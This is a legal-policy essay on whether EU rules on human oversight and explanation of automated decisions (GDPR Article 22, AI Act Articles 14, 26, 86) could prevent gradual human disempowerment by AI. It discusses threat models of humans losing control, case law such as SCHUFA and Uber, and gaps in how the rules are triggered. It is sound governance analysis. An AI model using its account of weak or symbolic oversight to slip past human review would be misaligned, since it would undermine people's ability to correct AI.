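# Human Oversight and Explanation Rules in AI Law as Protection Against Structural Disempowerment

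## Structural disempowerment and the legal rules that might prevent it

Structural disempowerment is the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgement within them. Companies, ministries and media organisations hand over one task after another to AI, often for good reasons, and after some years people can change very little about how those organisations behave. This can happen without a coup or a machine seizing power.

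European law already contains rules that keep people involved in some automated decisions. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. These rules mainly protect individuals, such as a loan applicant rejected by a faulty program. Whether they can also protect people's collective control over their institutions depends on how people would lose it.

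### How people could lose influence without an AI takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gives the fullest account of structural disempowerment. It attributes how well economies, states and cultures serve people to two kinds of influence. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting, suing and campaigning. Implicit influence comes from institutions needing people's labour, taxes and cooperation, as a factory needs workers and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Even if nobody votes, a government has a reason not to ruin its population's health, because doing so would also ruin its tax base.

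AI weakens both kinds of influence. Once an AI system can do a job more cheaply than a person, the employer no longer needs the worker and the state no longer needs the worker's income tax. AI weakens explicit influence less directly. Voting and suing work only if people understand what an institution is doing and officials have some reason to respect the result. Both conditions become harder to meet when AI systems advise ministers, draft legislation and carry out most administration.

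In the economy, a company that keeps its human staff while its rivals switch to cheaper AI loses business, so even managers who would prefer to employ people are under pressure to switch. Wages then make up a shrinking share of national income, and people who live on wages have less say, as customers, over what companies produce. AI also replaces people in jobs that involve making economic decisions, such as whom to hire and where to lend.

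Kulveit and co-authors compare states that could come to rely on AI with countries that live on oil revenue. A government that can sell oil depends less on its citizens' work for money and has less to fear if they refuse to pay taxes, so it has less reason to offer them representation. AI could put many more governments in this position by letting them draw revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. The comparison understates one part of the problem, because an oil state still needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, who may refuse orders, and AI could take over much of their work too. But it is also too pessimistic about institutions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built before such wealth arrives can survive it.

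Until now, people have made the songs, news and ideologies that other people take up, and ways of life that left their followers unable to work or raise children have tended to die out, which has helped keep harmful ideas in check. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and if human productivity no longer matters to a society's success, ideas that harm people can spread without this check.

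Losing influence in one domain also makes it harder to regain in others. Workers who want parliament to protect their jobs need political influence, which came partly from those jobs. Voters who want to reverse a policy have to organise, which becomes harder if the state can use AI to shape what they believe. Kulveit and co-authors think disempowerment could become global and permanent, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions, the aim of much technical safety research, would not be enough to prevent it. Every bank's lending system could do exactly what the bank wants while borrowers and bank employees still lose their influence over lending.

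People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a town's residents have lost control if they can no longer decide how their hospital treats them, even if the software that now runs the hospital has no goals of its own.

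People's influence can start to fall before they leave the workplace. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes an intermediate stage in which people working alone compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their output reflects their human members' values less faithfully than unaided work would, important work drifts away from human values even though every team still includes a person. This matters for any law that relies on a human presence. The stage is a conjecture about where present patterns could lead, and the study distinguishes it from the more permanent and pervasive loss that Kulveit and co-authors describe.

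### Oversight and understandability as remedies

Two of the remedies that Kulveit and co-authors propose resemble rules the EU has already adopted. They suggest that regulators require human oversight of critical decisions, and that AI systems or their outputs meet a standard of understandability, so that people can still navigate fields such as law and science on their own. They present the oversight proposal as a way to limit AI's influence and the understandability proposal as a way to strengthen human influence. They also want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing.

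They regard limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. By their argument, whoever obeys a limit gives up some of the speed or savings that AI offers, and that loss grows as AI improves. The competition that moves work to AI therefore also pushes companies and governments to loosen the limit.

### What critics dispute

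Many critics accept that most people may lose their influence because of AI, but doubt that everyone would. The AI governance researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case for this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to those owners. If AI systems earn wages, the supply of new AI workers may push those wages down to subsistence level, or governments can tax them heavily. People with money will then still decide which cultural products succeed. Davidson also points out that only a few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If AI is aligned, these leaders will have truthful assistants to warn them when they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to coordinate.

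Davidson therefore expects either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either, but calls the notes containing this figure very rough. The reasoning behind the figure is more substantial, because Davidson asks for a concrete account of how the people at the top would lose their position, which the original argument does not supply.

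One answer is that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. An owner whose AI systems make every investment, or a minister whose AI systems write every law, could end up in a similar position. The example is weak in one respect, because English kings did not lose their power without noticing. Parliament's side executed one king and drove out another before the office became ceremonial. Property is a stronger basis for a reply, because ownership lasts only as long as a state enforces it. If the state stops, people who live on capital alone have nothing to fall back on, like pensioners who lose their pensions and can't earn the money back as a worker could.

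It is also hard to decide whose wishes a government's "aligned" AI should follow. If it serves the head of government personally, it moves a republic much closer to dictatorship, but if it serves the institution, the head of government may be left approving whatever the institution's systems propose.

The study of oversight law doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to someone, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Davidson finds the gradual argument far more convincing when it describes most people losing influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. In that outcome, the public has still lost its collective control. A rule that kept ordinary people necessary to their institutions would be useful in either scenario.

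Two of Davidson's other objections bear on such rules. The first is that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could lead to better decisions, and a law that insists on human judgement could do harm. This is a fair reason not to treat every delegation as a loss, but it assumes that the AI is well aligned, and somebody has to be able to check that and take the decisions back if it is not. The second is that a slow problem leaves time to respond once it becomes visible. However, people can respond late only if they still have the knowledge and bargaining power to do so, and gradual disempowerment would wear away both.

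In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows them down. People in these scenarios watch their own decline, whereas people in the past have fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, and thinks the EU's traditions of market regulation and social protection may help it absorb the shock.

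The criticism is sound but incomplete. Smooth decline everywhere looks unlikely, but resistance draws much of its strength from institutions' dependence on people, which AI removes. A strike, for example, hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and stresses that early choices can become difficult to reverse. These points suggest that resistance will achieve most while institutions still need people, and will last longest where people have turned it into law. Oversight and explanation rules are one form that such law could take.

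### A harm to society that no individual can claim

Legal systems recognise harm to individuals more readily than harm to society. In *Beyond the individual*, Nathalie Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts the harms AI can cause by whose interest suffers. Her example is a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour. When the system leads to discrimination against one person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to all the people of colour subject to the system. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, here the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. A white resident whom the system never scans also has that interest, so the harm to society exceeds the sum of the harms to the group's members.

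Structural disempowerment is a societal harm. Even if an AI system decides every benefits claim correctly, so that claimants suffer no individual or collective harm, the public may still have lost its ability to change how the benefits system works. Smuha discusses a similar case, in which officials use AI to help them make decisions. If they cannot judge whether the AI's output is justified, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions, and this weakens the rule of law for everyone, including people who never deal with the office.

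Smuha's definition fits gradual disempowerment imperfectly because it requires a wrongful setback, and gradual disempowerment may involve no wrong at all. Each agency that delegates a task may act lawfully and even serve its clients better, so a court may find no wrongful act among several thousand decisions to delegate.

### The three legal provisions

The AI Act's *Article 14* requires that high-risk AI systems, those in the Act's listed categories, allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements to these dates.

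Article 86 of the same Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation. An affected person is someone about whom a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority) has made a decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right covers significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the AI Act's *Article 113*. However, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so there is some doubt about whether anyone can use the right before then.

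Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that Parliament and Council were still negotiating the European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR.

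The purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The other two provisions give rights to the person affected by a decision. Protecting the public's influence over institutions is not the stated purpose of any of the three, so any such protection would be a side effect.

### Four questions for any safeguard

A hypothetical benefits agency starts using an AI system to recommend which claims to pay. The recommendations are good, and a caseworker signs each one. Kulveit and co-authors' argument suggests four questions about any rule that applies to this agency.

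One test of a legal rule is whether its result changes as more decisions are delegated to AI. An agency might use an AI system only for simple renewals in the first year. Five years later it uses the system for every claim, and so do the tax office and the housing department. A rule applied to one system or one decision at a time will produce the same result in both years, although the public's position has changed a great deal.

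Requiring caseworkers' signatures may not keep people able to decide differently. A caseworker may have full authority to reject a recommendation but lack the time or knowledge to do so. Eventually, the agency may employ nobody who has ever assessed a claim unaided. The public, too, can demand a different policy only if somebody can explain the current one to them and somebody else can put a new one into practice.

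Implicit influence requires a separate test of whether the rule keeps institutions dependent on people, because an agency can have excellent overseers and still need very few people. When several hundred caseworkers handled the claims, a minister who wanted to apply an unlawful policy needed their cooperation, and they could refuse. If a dozen overseers now approve the system's output, the minister has far fewer people to persuade or replace.

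Finally, the rule may lose its effect because human review takes money and time, and looks more wasteful as the system improves. The agency's managers will be tempted to read the rule as narrowly as they can, turn review into a formality, or ask the legislature for an exemption. A private company with competitors abroad has stronger reasons to do the same.

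## Which decisions bring the rules into play

The hypothetical benefits agency must first work out whether the rules apply to it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to certain decisions about individuals, and the AI Act's oversight requirements apply to systems that their makers intend for certain purposes. An agency can delegate a good deal of work to AI in ways that meet neither test.

### The elements of Article 22

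The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, sets out three conditions from the article's first paragraph. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person concerned or affect them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 applies only if all three are met.

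The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The court relies on recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Even the result of a calculation can count as a decision, so a formal ruling is not required.

The word "solely" causes more trouble, because almost any organisation can put a person somewhere in the process. In joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, European data protection authorities explained that an employer or a bank cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely pass on the computer's result. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider the case. The benefits agency's decisions therefore fall outside Article 22 only if its caseworkers actually review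 them.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, as cancelling a benefit does. Rejecting a loan or job application has a similarly significant effect. Under the same guidelines, most targeted advertising would fall short of this threshold, although some may meet it, for example by exploiting a vulnerable person's debts. A system that chooses which news stories a person sees would usually fall short too, because no single choice changes much for the reader, even though a few million such choices a day can shape what a country talks about.

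Even when all three conditions hold, the exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent allow automation with safeguards. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU holds that these include the same minimum. The court also holds that national legislatures cannot use this exception to permit profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and data minimisation. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions.

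These exceptions are broad. The benefits agency cannot easily argue that it has a contract with its claimants, but parliament can pass a law that lets it decide every claim automatically. The agency then needs human reviewers only for claimants who ask for a review.

### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ in the judgment. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It matches each person with a group of people who have similar characteristics and looks at how that group behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued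 that it made no decisions because it only informed its business partners, who decided for themselves whom to lend to.

The Wiesbaden court that heard OQ's case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is poor. On those facts, the CJEU ruled that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee might still formally refuse the loan, but SCHUFA's score had in practice determined the outcome.

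The CJEU also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would owe her an explanation but could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Splitting the work would therefore let both companies avoid duties that either would have had if it had done everything alone.

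This reasoning makes Article 22 more sensitive to changes in people's roles over time. Suppose a bank's loan officers overrule a third of the scores in one year and hardly any five years later. The bank has kept the same procedure and staff, but its lending decisions now depend almost entirely on the scores. Under a rule that required only a human name on the form, this change would make no difference.

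It is less clear how far the ruling applies within one organisation. The argument about a gap in protection concerns situations with three parties, whereas a benefits agency that runs its own system holds all the information itself. But the argument about reliance applies equally to such an agency. If caseworkers almost always follow the system's recommendation, a claimant can argue that the recommendation was the decision. The agency could answer that its caseworkers agree with the system because it is usually right, and a high rate of agreement does not show whether the claimant or the agency is correct.

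In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points to a difficulty in applying it. The same score can be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion and a piece of information when another bank weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the result. Landlords, employers and insurers may use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions a United States law that gives consumers access to their scores however others use them. The proposal would be easier to apply, but the rules would no longer depend on how much the people at the bank still decide.

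German courts have since had to deal with this question of fact. Ruth Janal, in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), complained that most civil courts kept their old position after the CJEU's rulings and found new arguments for it. Three weeks later, on 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court's reasoning was less favourable to it than the result. The judges named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They sent the cases back to the court in Dresden, which must now examine whether each score really determined how a bank or shop treated the claimant.

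The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the company calculates only for consumers themselves. This follows from the CJEU's reasoning, since a number that no lender sees cannot determine a loan. But a person may have to do a lot of work before the rule applies, because whether a score was decisive depends on what happened inside a bank, which the applicant did not see. The CJEU addressed what the explanation must contain in a separate 2025 judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

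### When human involvement is only symbolic

In the SCHUFA case, the people whose role mattered worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. In the other common situation, a company says its own employees reviewed what its software flagged. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal took Uber to court after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team had examined each case, and in 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this.

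The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. In companion rulings on the same day, the court treated some of ride-hailing platforms' automated processes for assigning rides and calculating fares as decisions with significant effects on drivers. The harm from a single badly paid ride is small, but it accumulates across the rides that make up a driver's income.

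The rulings sensibly put the burden of proof on Uber, because a driver cannot know who looked at the file or for how long, whereas Uber can produce staff records, instructions and examples of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the software. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore has some reason to keep capable reviewers and evidence of their work. However, the court examined only a few dismissals, so it did not have to consider how many people Uber needed to manage its drivers or whether that number was falling.

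In a later and much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about the automation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

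### Why a prohibition constrains institutions more than a right to ask

Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this wording creates a right that people have to claim or a rule that organisations must follow anyway. The CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody affected objects.

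The difference is easiest to see in staffing. Suppose the benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year and a proper review takes half an hour. If the law forbids solely automated decisions, the agency needs 50,000 hours of review, or about 31 full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours a year. If the law only lets claimants ask for a review, and one in a hundred does, the agency needs 500 hours, less than a third of one caseworker's year. Both rules protect claimants who know about them and have the energy to use them. The prohibition also keeps about 30 more people in the agency who know how to assess a claim and could refuse to carry out an unlawful policy.

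Another weakness of a right on request is that people who speak the official language well and have dealt with offices before are more likely to ask for a review. The agency's managers then learn about the system's mistakes mainly from the claimants who are best at complaining. Under a prohibition, the organisation has to arrange for human involvement or find a valid exception before it makes its first decision, and a regulator can inspect these arrangements without waiting for someone to be harmed.

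A prohibition gives regulators the power to act early, but they also need the staff and the will to use it. The Uber fine is a reason not to expect too much from that power. Nobody had to invoke the prohibition, but the investigation still began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, passed on to the French regulator. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, and the European Data Protection Board published its notice in October 2026.

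The exceptions weaken the prohibition more directly. Once a contract, a law or consent permits automation, the affected person instead has a right to request human intervention, and the agency needs only part of one reviewer's time rather than 31 reviewers. Article 22 therefore protects human roles most strongly where no exception applies. Legislatures can widen the exceptions, and the EU is considering a proposal to rewrite the article. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 with new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D.

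### The rule began with a worry about institutions

Article 22 descends from the French data protection act of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour. The French parliament thus treated judging in court as something that people should do themselves.

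The European Commission adopted the weaker version when it drafted the first EU data protection law. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave every person a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated attributes such as their work performance or creditworthiness. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The GDPR, which replaced the directive, kept the core of this provision and added an exception for explicit consent.

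Lee Bygrave, a data protection scholar at the University of Oslo, traced the Commission's reasons in *Minding the Machine* (2001). In its 1990 proposal, the Commission worried that powerful institutions would make decisions based on a person's "data shadow" alone, and that individuals would lose the capacity to influence how those institutions decide. In 1992, it warned that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and beyond dispute, so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

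Both worries concern institutions as much as individuals. The first is close to the loss of explicit influence that Kulveit and co-authors describe, and the second resembles what they expect to happen inside ministries and companies. An official who abdicates responsibility does harm even when the software is right, because the official still holds the power to decide but no longer exercises it.

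The text the EU adopted contains little of this. It gives a right to the person an organisation makes a decision about, and does not specify what officials must remain able to do. Modern commentary also tends to explain the rule in terms of the individual. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's reference page, connects it with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the "mere object" of a machine's decision. The CJEU likewise says the rule's purpose is to protect individuals against particular risks to their rights and freedoms, such as discrimination. The Commission's early reasons can support a broad reading of Article 22, but the right still belongs to the person the decision is about.

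### How the AI Act selects systems

The AI Act starts from a different point. Its main test for the uses discussed here is whether the intended purpose of a system appears in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
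- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. Under employment, for instance, the list includes systems that filter job applications, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or monitor workers' performance. Under public services, it includes systems that assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. The benefits agency's system is therefore on the list regardless of how often its caseworkers follow its recommendations.

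The clearest contrast with Article 22 is that meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside that article but does not take a system off Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain that a person's presence does not change what the system is for. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so it would make little sense if having oversight removed that requirement.

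Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of work that a person has already completed; detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

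A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption never applies to it. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. Software that sorts benefit claims by form type would probably qualify for the exemption, but software that estimates which claimants are likely to be dishonest would not, even if it only prepared files for a caseworker.

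The provider, the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides whether the exemption applies. Jade Kowalski of the law firm DAC Beachcroft calls this self-assessment in *AI Act* (2026). The provider must write down its reasoning before the system reaches the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The AI Omnibus kept these duties but reduced the information required for registration. No authority has to approve the exemption in advance, and neither the caseworkers who will use the system nor the public has a say in it.

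This lets a company with an interest in selling the system make the initial decision about whether it needs human oversight. The practical arguments for this are that a regulator would face a long backlog if it had to approve every piece of office software, and that the provider usually knows the system best. But if a provider wrongly claims the exemption, users may never learn that the oversight rules should have applied, and catching the error depends on someone noticing the database entry and doubting it.

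The European Commission's draft guidelines are meant to make evasion harder. The Commission says a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. It also wants authorities to assess linked components together. If one module summarises a claimant's file, another assigns it a category and a third proposes an outcome, the provider cannot exempt each as a minor task when their combined output materially influences the decision. The guidelines apply the same principle to AI agents that coordinate. This is better than assessing one tool at a time, since an agency is likely to automate a job in pieces.

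General-purpose AI raises a different problem because its providers sell one product for thousands of uses. According to DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, the draft guidelines effectively presume that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them in all its documentation. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service may not be enough if the advertising recommends the product for it. The final guidelines may differ. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, and Kowalski expected them by the end of the year.

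Some of the limits follow from Annex III's focus on natural persons. A system that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but according to the European Commission, the credit category does not cover systems that assess only companies. This holds even when the owner personally backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A bank could therefore let AI decide which businesses in a region receive money without falling under the credit category, although those decisions affect which jobs exist there. Annex III also includes some uses that involve no decision about a particular person, such as safety components in the electricity supply and systems intended to influence how people vote, but these are exceptions.

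Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within the eight existing areas and create risks comparable to those of the uses already listed. A use outside those areas requires new legislation. The criteria that the Commission must consider are closely related to structural disempowerment. They include how widely organisations use a system, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how far people depend on its outcome and whether they can realistically avoid it. The Commission could therefore classify a type of system as high-risk once most offices use it, even if it was harmless when only a few did.

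Yet these criteria only help establish whether a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission must consider a system's benefits for "individuals, groups, or society at large", but the criteria include no matching entry for harm to society as a whole. Smuha's distinction between individual, collective and societal harm therefore matters in practice here. The power has also had little effect on Annex III so far. Reed Smith, another law firm, noted that the AI Omnibus added no high-risk use to it.

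### Triggers in other countries

Other legal systems have also had to define which decisions their rules cover. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) follow the European model and attach rights to automated decisions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal government departments. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI in listed fields. California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

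| Rule | What triggers it | Does human involvement matter to the trigger? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, PIPL Article 24 | Automated decisions; further rights if they have a major influence on a person's interests | Yes, for the right to refuse | Duties of transparency and fairness; right to an explanation and to refuse solely automated decisions |
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Yes | Right to request a review |
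| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system that makes or supports an administrative decision | No | Impact assessment; a human takes the final decision at the higher impact levels |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI in a listed field that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights | The Act's definition does not mention it | Risk management, explanation and human supervision |
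| California, automated decision rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as on jobs, housing or credit | Yes, if the person understands the output, reviews it and can change the decision | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

Brazil's rule protects human roles the least of the five. The original 2018 law required a human to do the review, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the provision took effect. A company can therefore use an automated system to handle a complaint about an automated decision.

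Canada's rule is the most useful for the benefits agency. It applies even when a system only supports an official, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone sign off on the output, and it requires a person to make the final decision when the stakes are high. It also requires the department to assess the system's impact before using it, when people can still decide against it. But the rule covers only the federal administration, and because it is a directive, a government can change it more easily than a statute.

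California's definition has a different merit, because it spells out what counts as human involvement. A company does not escape the rules by employing a reviewer who does not know how to interpret a score or has no power to depart from it. European regulators and the Amsterdam court reached a similar position by interpreting the word "solely". Businesses can still choose between offering people rights against the automation and employing someone who really decides. The second option is better for collective influence, but it is also likely to cost more.

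### What these triggers register and what they miss

Rules triggered by a single decision about one person work well at catching cases where a machine has in effect decided something important for that person. Since the SCHUFA judgment, they can apply even when a human formally made the final decision. Within that range, the rules cover more cases as reliance on AI grows. For example, as bank employees stop questioning credit scores, more of those scores count as decisions.

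But the test applies to each decision separately, so its result is the same however many claims the benefits agency automates. The agency may meanwhile lose most of its experienced caseworkers, but that loss does not appear in any individual claim, and a judge hearing a claimant's case has no reason to look for it.

This kind of trigger also misses the agency's most important choices, because they are not about any particular person. Suppose the system sends claims that score above 60 for investigation, and a manager raises that threshold to 65. Several thousand households may get their money sooner, and some fraud may go undiscovered. A claimant can challenge a decision that applies the threshold, but Article 22 does not require a human to have set it. If another AI system adjusted the threshold every week to save money, people would have lost influence over the agency's policy even though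 caseworkers reviewed every claim.

The AI Act's trigger avoids some of these problems because it applies to the system from the start and does not depend on a disputed decision. It would cover a benefits system even if the system never made a mistake and caseworkers reviewed it perfectly. The trigger still applies to one system with one intended purpose, however many offices use it. The spread of a technology counts only when the Commission uses its power to amend the list. Many uses with no identifiable affected person, such as drafting legislation, fall outside both triggers.

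## What the law asks of the human overseer

If the benefits agency's system is on the high-risk list, the agency needs to assign human overseers to it. The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the system's provider and its deployer, in this case the agency. Article 14 covers how the provider must design the system, and Article 26 covers what kind of people the deployer must choose as overseers. The AI Omnibus did not change the oversight wording in either article.

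### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act first requires high-risk systems to be designed so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The agency therefore can't leave oversight to a second AI system, although its overseers may use software to help them. The word "effectively" gives regulators a reason to check more than whether somebody holds the title of overseer.

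The second paragraph directs oversight at risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or foreseeable misuse. It emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a final safeguard against the faults of one system. If an overseer realises that nobody at the agency can assess a claim unaided any more, that is a serious problem, but this paragraph does not clearly cover it.

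The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the claimant's file beside the recommendation. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second caseworker read every refusal, or it can do both.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do:

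- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

The provider has to enable these only "as appropriate and proportionate". All five are also abilities, so an overseer can have them all and still approve every recommendation.

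The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it separately. The more the system is used, the more people the deployer needs. If a system produced 300 matches a day and each person took ten minutes to check a match, the two checks per match would take 100 hours in total, which is more than 12 people could do in an eight-hour day.

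However, this requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could greatly weaken the rule.

### What Article 26 adds

The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page in its online guide to the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but this article does not require their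 consent.

"Authority" and "support" are the most useful words here for keeping people able to decide differently. A caseworker whose manager penalises every departure from the recommendation has little authority in practice. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. It sets no minimum time per case or number of overseers, so the agency could give the job to 50 experienced caseworkers or to three.

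It is disputed how far the deployer must carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and that the duty to monitor requires only passive observation. This would leave a large gap in the rules, because the deployer is closest to the people the system affects. But Article 26 can also be read as requiring the deployer to implement the measures. It describes the deployer's freedom to organise its resources as being "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that the deployer will implement them. A court could reasonably rely on those words, though an explicit duty would have been safer.

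### A power that nobody has to use

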